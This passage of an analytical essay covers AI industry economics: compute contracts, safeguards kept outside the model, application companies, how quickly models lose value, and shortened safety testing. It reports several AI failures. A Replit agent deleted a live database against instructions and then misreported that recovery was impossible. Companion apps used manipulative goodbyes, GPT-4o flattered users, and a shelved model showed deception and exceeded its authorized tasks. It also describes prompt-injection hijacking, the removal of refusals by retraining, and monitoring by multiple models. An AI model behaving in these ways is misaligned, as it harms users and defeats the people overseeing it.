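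Long contracts add to the pressure on labs. Anthropic's minimum payment to Microsoft averages about $570 million a month over the contract's term. If Anthropic paused training to investigate a fault, it would still owe the money, though it could limit the loss by using the computers for safety research or to serve customers. The contract makes Anthropic, rather than Microsoft, responsible for finding a use for the capacity.

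While chips are scarce, wide deployment also competes with training, since a chip serving Copilot requests can't train a model at the same time. A glut of chips would remove that limit. Labs could then rent more capacity for less money, and cloud companies would be eager to rent it to them.

### Assuming that the model is compromised

Nadella told 20VC that he used to expect models to become aligned as they grew, meaning they would reliably pursue what people intend. According to 鲍, he no longer believes this and doubts that developers can fix the problem late in training. He thinks alignment has to be built into a model's weights from the start. Until that works, he advises companies to assume that an advanced model is already compromised and put the safeguards outside it.

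One such safeguard is to separate a model's ability from its permission to act. An agent that handles refunds, for example, can recommend any amount, but separate software pays no more than $100 without a manager's approval. The limit holds even if an attacker takes control of the model. This safeguard works equally well for cheap and expensive models, so it is useful for companies that want to use the DeepSeek models that CAISI found easy to hijack.

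Microsoft sells two products for this purpose, Agent 365 and Purview. According to 鲍, they give each agent its own identity and record its actions and reasoning, and several independent models then check the record. In September, Nadella also called for third-party testing. 林 (2026) reports in *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* that Nadella compared unsafe behavior by an agent to a fault that makes a database lose data, which engineers have to stop and fix.

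Selling safeguards separately can help fund them during a price war, because customers can keep paying for control over their agents even if the price of models falls to cost. Two months after launch, companies had registered nearly 40 million agents with Agent 365, and customers had bought millions of seats of a package that includes it. The package also includes Copilot, so these sales don't show how much customers would pay for safety alone. They also don't measure how many accidents the products prevented.

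Microsoft sells models, the software that coordinates them and the tools that control them, so its advice leads customers to its own products. But selling all three also means Microsoft can profit from better safeguards, which a company selling only cheap tokens may not be able to do.

### Where these safeguards stop

Permission limits control what an agent does, but not what a person does with its answer. If a criminal asks for code to attack a hospital and then runs it on another computer, a spending limit or an approval step would not stop the attack. Only a filter on the request or the answer, or a check on the customer, could do so.

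A large catalog can make misuse harder to prevent. Nadella told investors that customers "can't be subject to the refusals of one model", and gave the breach at Hugging Face as an example of why defenders need several. That is a good point about defenders, but an attacker also needs only one model that complies. Microsoft lists quality, latency (how quickly a model responds), cost and compliance as the grounds for choosing a model. Under these criteria, harm to third parties matters only if the law or the customer makes it a compliance issue. A cloud company could solve much of this problem by applying the same filter to every model, or by checking who the customer is before offering the less restrictive ones.

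Using several models to check an agent's records helps only if the models make different mistakes. If each of three models misses 10% of dangerous actions and their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss one in a thousand. If they all miss the same actions, as similar models may, they still miss one in ten. The models also need access to the agent's reasoning, and Nadella has criticized closed labs for hiding it even from partners they trust.

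Many uses of AI don't pass through a cloud company's safeguards. A customer who rents only the chips can load an open-weight model and run it without the filters in Foundry or Bedrock. The cloud company can check who is paying and can close the account, but it may never see the requests. Microsoft has arranged to offer Mistral's models on systems that customers run completely disconnected from the internet, which some governments and companies want for security. Nvidia has even less control over how buyers use its chips.

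Under Z.ai's license for its open-weight model GLM-5.3, a company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in revenue over 12 months must pass a Z.ai security review before offering the model commercially, according to Tunguz. This covers the largest cloud companies. Smaller hosts don't need the review, though they have less money for safeguards and more reason to accept any customer.

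## Companies that build products on other firms' models

An application company can rent the same model as its competitors, from the same catalogs and at about the same price, so it has to compete in other ways. It can release a product before anyone else does, or sign up users who will then find it tedious to leave. It can also hold their attention longer and collect data on what they do.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has used such data to improve its product. Its autocomplete feature suggests the next few lines of a program, and the programmer accepts or ignores them. In September 2025 the company reported training the feature, which handled more than 400 million requests a day, on those choices. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. A competitor with few users can't collect that much data, so companies have a reason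 to sign users up early. But the data record only whether programmers accepted a suggestion, so one with a hidden security flaw counts as a success if it's accepted.

### Coding tools

Companies that make coding tools compete on speed and on how much their agents can do without supervision. In October 2025 Cursor launched a model that it said was four times as fast as similarly capable ones, along with an interface for running up to eight agents at once. A month earlier, Replit, whose agent builds whole applications for people who may not know how to program, had advertised that its agent could work alone for 200 minutes. When an agent works that long without stopping for approval, its user has no chance to catch a mistake until it has finished.

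In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's agent and told it to make no more changes. The agent deleted his live database, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data.

The agent had been working directly on the live database, which only Lemkin's written instruction protected. Software companies normally keep a separate copy for testing. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and within days the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. A more obedient model would have made the accident less likely, but only a technical barrier could have ruled it out. Replit had released its agent without this protection, as one would expect of a firm in a hurry, but one incident can't show that haste was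 the reason.

### Companions and chatbots

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters and imitations of famous people. It trained its own models at first, but said in 2024 that it would use other firms' models more. Companion apps compete for users' attention, and some try to keep users from leaving.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps, including Character.AI. More than a third of the apps' replies were meant to keep the user there, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger more than enjoyment, and the pushiest replies made them more likely to want to quit the app. One of the six apps didn't use these tactics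 at all, so companies that build on language models can choose to avoid them.

Lawsuits against Character.AI have also focused on design. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide after months of conversations with its characters. She objected to characters that claimed to be real people and to an interface that showed the three dots used to indicate that a person is typing. In May 2025 the judge let most of the case proceed and treated the app as a product whose design could be defective.

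*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that other families also sued Character.AI, and that the company had settled by June 2026. By then, courts had also rejected the argument that Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post, covers chatbots. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in 2025 the app's characters encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi (2026) could not reproduce this behavior when reporting *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*. The company had added safety measures since 2025, though a journalist's short test can't show how well they work.

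A companion app spends more to hold users' attention than a social network does, because it needs computing power to produce every reply. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs, possible liability from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company had made its product worse and was still burning through cash.

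General chatbots can develop similar faults when a company trains them to please users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Some of its testers had felt something was wrong, but users in trials liked the new version, and OpenAI released it.

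Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled in August over social media. The states share lawyers and long identical passages, so their complaints aren't eight independent findings.

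### Personal agents

A personal agent can do little until its user connects some accounts. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse can access emails, logins and calendars (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). A user who switches agents has to reconnect every account, which adds to the first-mover advantage of an agent that has already learned its user's preferences.

OpenAI launched its Dots agents on September 29, 2026, less than a day after delaying its GPT-6.1 Astra model over safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Dots used the existing GPT-6 Astra, and each agent got its own computer in the cloud. OpenAI still entered the competition for accounts despite holding back the newer model. Delaying a new model doesn't limit the risks of an older one that can now send emails and spend money.

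At first, only subscribers paying $100 a month could use Dots. On December 2, OpenAI extended them to the $20 plan and to Europe (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). The company said it had spent the two months in between making them more reliable with the help of its most active users.

The wider release also depended on lower costs. OpenAI now sends many tasks to cheaper models, and it says GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the more difficult everyday tasks. If one person's errands cost $70 a month on Astra (an invented figure), they would cost about $10 on Sol, which a $20 subscription can cover. OpenAI, itself a frontier lab, is doing what Nadella advises Microsoft's customers to do and saving its best model for work that needs it. It is extending the service while short of money. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion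 in cash this year.

Capelouto (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* that Dots also connect to the workplace services Slack and Microsoft Teams. Each added connection makes an agent more useful but also increases the harm a hijacker could do. If an attacker hides instructions in an email, an agent that can only read mail might leak the user's mail. An agent with access to a payment card and an employer's messages could do much more damage. Companies that compete to hold accounts have a reason to make those accounts as easy as possible to connect.

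### When the supplier is also a competitor

OpenAI's entry into agents is a problem for startups that build them on its models. Companies that build coding tools on Anthropic's models face the same problem, because Anthropic also sells its own tool, Claude Code.

Suppose a coding startup charges $20 a month and pays a lab $15 for the tokens an average customer uses, which cost the lab $5 to produce. If the lab sells its own coding tool for $15, it makes $10 on each customer, while a startup that matches that price has nothing left to pay its staff. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the lab's price and its cost is realistic, since Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was nearly seven times what it spent on serving tokens. If competition pushed the price of tokens down to $5, the startup and the lab would have the same token costs. Application companies therefore have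 a lot to gain from models becoming a commodity.

A lab can also refuse to sell. In mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Ramzanali and Wheeler use this case to argue for regulation in a May 2026 Brookings commentary, *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. They note that application companies paid more than $37 billion for access to models in 2025, three times as much as the year before. They also warn that if SpaceX bought Cursor, Cursor would have a reason to favor SpaceX's Grok models, and SpaceX would have a reason to favor Cursor. SpaceX completed the purchase in August.

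Ramzanali and Wheeler want to treat model makers somewhat like railroads and telephone companies, which had to serve all customers on fair terms. Their rule would prohibit unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality. A lab could not cut off a customer for competing with it, or slow a competitor's requests while speeding up its own. It also could not use customers' data to copy their products. Congress or the states could pass such a law. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already bans similar conduct by large platforms, but the European Commission recently decided not to extend it to generative AI.

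This rule is needed more when models are less interchangeable. A company that sorts customer emails could switch to another supplier within days if its current one cut it off. A coding company whose customers want the best model has fewer alternatives, so the three labs that Ramzanali and Wheeler call dominant have more power over it.

The proposal would also affect safety, since cutting off access is a lab's strongest means of controlling a careless application company. A ban on unjust discrimination should still allow this, but a company that lost access could claim that safety was a pretext, and a lab that feared a lawsuit might wait too long to act. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by requiring labs to publish their safety conditions in advance and apply them to their own products.

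### Switching to Chinese models

An application company can also avoid depending on a lab by downloading a free model and running it itself. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on three American companies that had done this with Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

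Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its main model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on code (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*).

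American companies that build on Chinese models do so largely because of price and adaptability. Airbnb reportedly preferred Qwen to American models because it was cheaper and faster, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. The chairmen leading the congressional inquiry found no American model that matched the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility together. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

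DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately. Anysphere told the committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese models, citing geopolitical risk rather than a fault in the models.

The committees picked these companies as examples, so the report can't show how common the practice is. But it suggests that estimates based on spending, such as Ramp's for open-weight models, may miss companies that use the models for free. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing and had no contract with them, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

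Customers may not know which model they are using. The public learned which model Composer 2 was based on only after an outside developer identified it. A company that wanted to avoid models with weak safeguards could not have known from the product's name whether it was using one. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The list would also help buyers who care about a model's safety but not where it was made.

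### Who is responsible

A company that sells an AI product often did not train the model, so it knows little about how the model learned to behave. But it can find out who uses the product and how, which the model's developer often can't see. A lab that sells access through an API receives the requests, but it may not know that a user is 13 or that a database is live. A developer that publishes its model's weights doesn't see the requests at all.

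| Failure | What the model's developer can do | What the application company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes live data | Train the model to follow instructions more reliably | Keep the agent away from live data |
| Companion discourages a teenager from leaving | Train the model to recognize distress | Check ages, change the characters, limit use |
| Hidden instructions hijack an agent | Train the model to resist them | Limit permissions and require approval |
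| Someone removes a downloaded model's refusals | Little after release | Add its own filters |

Both companies can reduce most of these risks, so each may leave the work to the other. In Tsoy's model of downstream firms, the provider can recover part of the cost through its fee. But Airbnb and DoorDash pay no fee to the makers of their Chinese models and have no contract for sharing the cost, so they have to pay for safeguards themselves or go without them.

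According to Bot Mutiny, the House report describes a test on the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Retraining the model, at an estimated cost of $4,400, reduced the share of requests it refused from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

American courts have not settled how to divide responsibility. In Garcia's case, the judge also let claims against Google proceed, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI's product. The parties settled before a trial could test that theory. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues that chatbot companies should have a legal duty of care, in place of voluntary commitments. Injured users would then know which company to sue, even if it isn't clear who caused the fault in the model.

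The defendant may have no money, though. After Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 attorneys general asked the court to protect children and consumers in any sale of its business or assets (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers*, 2026). If the sale has no conditions, a buyer could acquire the users and their private conversations without taking on the old company's safety commitments.

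### Why application companies might be careful

Application companies have some advantages in making AI safe. Airbnb knows which mistakes matter in a conversation about a refund, and it can test a model on its own past cases. Alibaba can't do this for every company that downloads Qwen. Airbnb can also limit its assistant to questions about travel, so that a stranger can't use it to plan a cyberattack. Running the models in the United States has also substantially reduced the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledge.

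An application company also deals directly with its customers, so it can respond quickly to complaints. Replit began separating its databases within days of Lemkin's public complaint. In November 2025, after families sued, Character.AI stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. Both companies acted only after someone had been harmed, but a model maker further from the customer might have taken longer.

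Being able to switch models could also give application companies influence over the labs. If DoorDash found that a model was easy to hijack, the company could stop using it for most purposes almost at once, and a lab that expected this would have a reason to fix the fault. But DoorDash would have to test for hijacking and care about the result. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, doubts that companies will. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes him as saying that they "ignore security and safety issues" to save money up front. Airbnb's choice of American servers suggests that his claim is too broad, at least when the company's own customers are at risk.

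Customer pressure works best when customers can see the damage and blame the product for it. A programmer notices a missing database within minutes, but a teenager who is becoming dependent on a companion app may have no complaint. The parents who would complain don't use the app and may not know anything is wrong.

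## How quickly each model loses its value, and the pressure to release the next

A company that can switch models easily, as DoorDash can, stops paying extra for a model as soon as a cheaper one is good enough. The model is therefore a short-lived asset for the lab that made it. The lab pays for research and training before release, earns a good margin until rivals offer the same ability for less, and then needs a newer model to sell.

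The pressure to release the next model quickly comes largely from weaker models catching up, and it doesn't depend on there being a final prize. When an open-weight model matches last spring's best closed model, customers can switch to it for work that needs only that level of capability.

### Each model as a separate investment

In Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential*, early in 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei explained how a lab can lose money even when each of its models is profitable. Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on training a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it makes $2 billion over its life. But in that second year the lab also spends $10 billion on training a successor, so it loses $7 billion that year. Amodei stressed that these numbers were illustrative and not Anthropic's own.

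Patel objected that a lab has to release the next model, because otherwise it would make a profit for two months and then lose its margin. Amodei agreed that a lab would fall behind if it stopped training. He expects the losses to end when training budgets level off and each model costs about as much as the one before. He also doubts that margins will fall to zero. He expects three or four firms to survive, as in cloud computing, because entry is so expensive, and he thinks their models differ more than cloud services do.

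His example depends on how long a model keeps its margin. At $3 billion a year after running costs, the first model earns back its training cost in four months. Its successor, which costs $10 billion to train, also takes four months if it earns ten times as much. If it earns only three times as much, it takes more than 13 months, and rivals may have matched it by then.

Judging profit one model at a time may also be misleading. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that this includes reinforcement learning. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, 10²⁶ operations cost about $200 million. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first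 half of 2026. Some of that went on larger models, since not all Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. But much of it must have gone on experiments that serve many models or none, so each model looks more profitable when only its own training is counted than when the research behind it is included.

### How long a lead lasts

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability using 1,324 scores from 38 tests. The table uses the paper's capability scores for some well-known models to show how long each one led before another of the 179 clearly beat it.

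| Model | Released | Capability score | Time until a clearly better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.60 | 12 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 1.67 | 2 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.77 | 1 month |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 1.81 | 3 months |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 2.16 | 3 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 2.28 | 4 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.51 | 4 months |
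| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.65 | – |

The list leaves out some models, including an improved GPT-4 from November 2023, so it overstates how long the original GPT-4 led. In several rows, the better model came from the same company, as when OpenAI replaced o1 with o3 and o3 with GPT-5. This suggests that a lab's own releases can end a model's lead just as a rival's can.

The best ten models were within about 0.2 points of one another when Ho and colleagues wrote, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year. At that rate, 0.2 points is a little over four months of progress. The pace seems to have roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 points a year to 0.69, which would have shortened the time a 0.2-point lead lasts from about seven months to three and a half. The method for detecting such changes gives many false alarms, so the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

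Amodei (2026) estimates in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the leading American companies are usually no more than a few months apart, and that their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Companies also release new models about as often as those gaps would suggest. From April to October 2026, Moonshot released one about every three months and Meta slightly more often.

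A model can stay in use long after it loses its lead. GPT-4o led the list for only a month, yet users protested when OpenAI removed it in August 2025, 15 months after its release. Sellers also rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, so much of the loss in value comes from customers moving to newer models. A lab can therefore charge for having the best model only during its four months or so of leadership, but customers may keep paying for that model for longer.

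### How fast catching up gets cheaper

Better training methods let a follower reach the same level with less computing power. Ho and colleagues estimate how much less with a simple equation:

C = k log F + b

C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations used to train it, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, which averaged 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation came in several sizes built the same way. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

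At that rate, a follower needs 41% of the leader's computing power six months later and 17% after a year. However, the estimates range from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, mainly because k differs so much across the three Llama generations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of about threefold, at which the follower would need 58% after six months. It also estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before.

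In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A lead based on methods should be easier to copy than one based on data centers, if rivals can learn or rediscover what the leader did. The same methods shorten the life of the leader's investment in one model and make the next model cheaper to build.

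Training a frontier model may be getting more expensive while reproducing the previous frontier gets cheaper. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) forecasts that training a frontier model will cost $18–38 billion by 2030, up from about $1.5 billion in 2026. The forecast assumes that labs use 2.5 times as much computing power each year while the cost per operation falls by only 10–25%. Meanwhile, the cost of reproducing the previous frontier from an open-weight model falls toward $5 million. Matsuoka compares the result to the car industry, where luxury makers recover their development costs from the few buyers who want the best.

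Kaplan's figures cast doubt on the upper half of that comparison. If Anthropic could advance the frontier in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, training runs don't have to grow as steadily as the forecast assumes. The lower half depends only on free models improving and on developers knowing how to build on them.

### What a six-week delay costs

Suppose rivals will match a model on a fixed date, whatever its developer does. Releasing the model six weeks late then removes 12% of its selling life if it would have sold for 12 months, or 23% if it would have sold for six months.

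The delay costs more if earnings fall over the model's life, because the lost weeks are the ones when the model would have earned the most. In the table, monthly earnings either stay level or fall steadily from the planned release until rivals catch up.

| Selling life | Loss if earnings stay level | Loss if they fall by half | Loss if they fall to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12% | 15% | 22% |
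| 6 months | 23% | 29% | 41% |

The effect on profit is even larger, because the lab has already paid for training. Amodei's example model earns $3 billion a year after running costs, so a six-week delay costs the lab about $350 million. That is 17% of the $2 billion the model makes after training costs if it lasts 12 months, and 69% of the $500 million it makes if it lasts six.

These figures are upper limits for most labs. The lab's previous model stays on sale during the delay. If it brings in 60% of what the new one would, a six-week delay costs $140 million instead of $350 million. Business customers also take time to approve a new model, so sales often start slowly. If rivals delay as well, they catch up later, and the model keeps most of its selling life.

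Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, provides a way to see how a short life affects the length of development. In one example, a model's quality after t months is 1 − e^(−γt), where 1 is the best it could ever be and γ sets how quickly work improves it. A firm with no competitors earns most by releasing at

t = (1/γ) ln((γ + r)/r)

where r is the monthly discount rate. If γ is 0.2 and r is 1%, the firm works on the model for about 15 months and reaches 95% of the best possible quality. Now suppose that other companies' progress also takes 8% a month off what any given model would earn. Adding this to r gives 9%, and the best time to release comes after about six months, at 69%. The firm hurries although being first brings it no extra customers.

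In the same example, the harm a model does is (1 − q)², where q is its quality, so the earlier release does about 42 times as much harm. That figure depends on Qi's assumption that more development always makes a model safer. The assumption often fails for frontier models, because a few more months of training can also make a model better at hacking. A model's short life is dangerous mainly when it cuts development time that would have gone to testing and repair.

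### Less time for testing

The best-known evidence that labs have shortened their tests comes from *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, an April 2025 Financial Times article. It reported that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months in. OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had made the work faster, and that it was confident in its methods.

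Both accounts can be true. Software can run thousands of standard questions overnight, but people need time to think of an attack that nobody has tried. Cutting testing from months to days would matter most for abilities that no existing test covers.

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives a formula for how weaker testing raises the chance of missing a dangerous capability. If a model is a distance d past a danger threshold, and tests detect danger at a rate r for each unit of that distance, the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−rd). With r = 3 and d = 1, testers miss it 5% of the time. If they had half the time and this halved r, they would miss it 22% of the time. If automation also doubled what they could do in an hour, r would stay at 3 and they would still miss it 5% of the time. We can't tell from the press reports which case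 is closer to what happened at OpenAI, because they give the time allowed for testing but not what the tests found.

Competitive pressure has also affected labs' plans and promises. According to Qi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "Code Red" in December 2025 after Google's Gemini passed ChatGPT on important tests, and moved resources from planned products to a faster response. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training or delay releases if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said that stopping wouldn't help anyone if rivals carried on. Qi calls such episodes the predictable result of a race.

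### Two labs hold back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and cited a Wall Street Journal account of more deception and trouble keeping to authorized tasks. OpenAI had already paid to train the model and was about to start earning money from it. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the company lost weeks of sales rather than a whole generation's.

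Customers would also have noticed the faults. An agent that deceives its user or exceeds its instructions is a worse product, and OpenAI was about to sell agents with access to people's email and money. The decision is good evidence that a lab will delay a model that could hurt its own customers, but weaker evidence that it would delay one that obeys its user perfectly and is dangerous to everyone else.

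On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve alignment and the protection of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted it. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

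The six-week delay is about a third of the four-month gap between leading models, and Amodei calls it very substantial. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over that research. These estimates are medians from a forecasting model, and Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low.

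The same reasoning applies to the commercial cost of pausing pretraining. Pretraining begins well before a model goes on sale, and a lab can keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning in the meantime. Some readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural break between projects. Another replied that someone would expose a false claim made so publicly. Moving 100 specialists is harder to explain as a natural break, since they could have been improving the next product.

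The pause on general release is the more direct test, because it holds back models that Anthropic could otherwise sell. It is also a precaution against misuse, which mainly harms people who aren't Anthropic's customers. How much the pause costs Anthropic depends on how long it lasts and whether approved partners can still buy the models.

### Who can afford to wait

Anthropic had strong sales when it made these decisions. In the first half of 2026, it earned about $13.9 billion after the cost of serving customers, or $3.2 billion every six weeks. Rojas notes that its current models stayed on sale. If the delay cost Anthropic a tenth of those earnings for six weeks, it would lose $320 million, which is less than it must pay Microsoft for computing power in an average month. A lab selling tokens at cost would have no such earnings to absorb the loss.

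But revenue can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI shelved its model in a year when it reportedly expected to burn $45 billion. It could wait because investors were covering its losses and it had other models to sell. Both companies had a source of funding and an older product that customers still wanted, which a startup with one model and a few months of cash does not have.

Investors could have made the delay more expensive, since Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks. Instead, its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence that investors value caution, but they clearly didn't treat a six-week delay as a disaster.

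Some of Anthropic's precautions also protect its business. A thief who copied the weights wouldn't need months to match the model, so better security lengthens the model's commercial life. Caution also helps with hiring. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then usually take an interest in it. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts this only in part, saying the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no choice.

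Each lab would lose less by delaying a model if its rivals delayed at the same time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan welcomes the idea but notes that pretraining loss doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. Labs could therefore stop at the same limit and keep competing on reinforcement learning, and progress there also makes existing models lose their value sooner.

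### When the next model stops paying

If models lose their value fast enough, a lab may decide not to build the next one. Suppose the next model costs $2 billion to build and would earn $3 billion a year after running costs. The lab makes $1 billion if the model sells for 12 months, but loses $500 million if it sells for only six. A lab that expected only commodity sales would cut its budget or wait and copy another lab.

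Cutting the budget may reduce capability less than one might expect. Amodei told Patel that reducing research from 70% of a lab's computing power to 50% would make the next model only about 1.4 times smaller, and that each extra dollar spent on training adds less than the one before. A lab whose models lose their value quickly could therefore spend less on each one and still compete. This would slow progress at the frontier somewhat, but the lab would be just as eager to release the models it trained.

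If some labs dropped out, the others would have fewer rivals, and their models would keep their value for longer. A six-week delay would then cost them a smaller share of each model's earnings, and training a new model would be profitable again. This is roughly the market of three or four firms that Amodei expects. Before the market settled, though, the weakest labs would be short of money and choosing what to cut. Safety tests are easier to cut than training, because a lab can sell a model without them.

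A lab might also keep building models that lose money, either to protect a finished product that customers find hard to leave or to be among the leaders when AI begins to improve itself. If those goals matter more to the lab than the models' sales, each model's short life wouldn't slow it down. It would still want to train the next model, and its shrinking income from the current one would give it a reason to release the new model quickly.

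## Lobbying over whether to regulate models or their uses

A lab loses less by delaying a model if its rivals have to delay too, and a law can make all of them wait. Lawmakers can put duties such as pre-release testing on the companies that develop models (model-level regulation), or put duties on whoever applies a model to a purpose such as lending or medicine (use-level regulation). Firms that give models away, or build products on other firms' models, have often asked lawmakers to regulate uses rather than model development.

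### Who would pay

A company that publishes a model's weights can test the model first, but it can't see what people later do with their copies. A duty to test before release costs the company about as much as it costs a closed lab. A duty to monitor users, or liability for what they do, is much worse for the company, because it would have to pay for harm it can't detect or stop.

Companies that build on models worry that developers will pass on their costs. In the earlier example, a $20 million test added 20 cents per million tokens at a small developer and 2 cents at one ten times its size. A startup that buys a trillion tokens a year would pay an extra $200,000 to the small developer but $20,000 to the large one. A startup that runs a free model worries instead that the developer will stop publishing its models.

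But builders could also gain from model-level rules. If the law regulates only uses, a builder has to show that its product is safe, often without knowing how the model inside it was trained.

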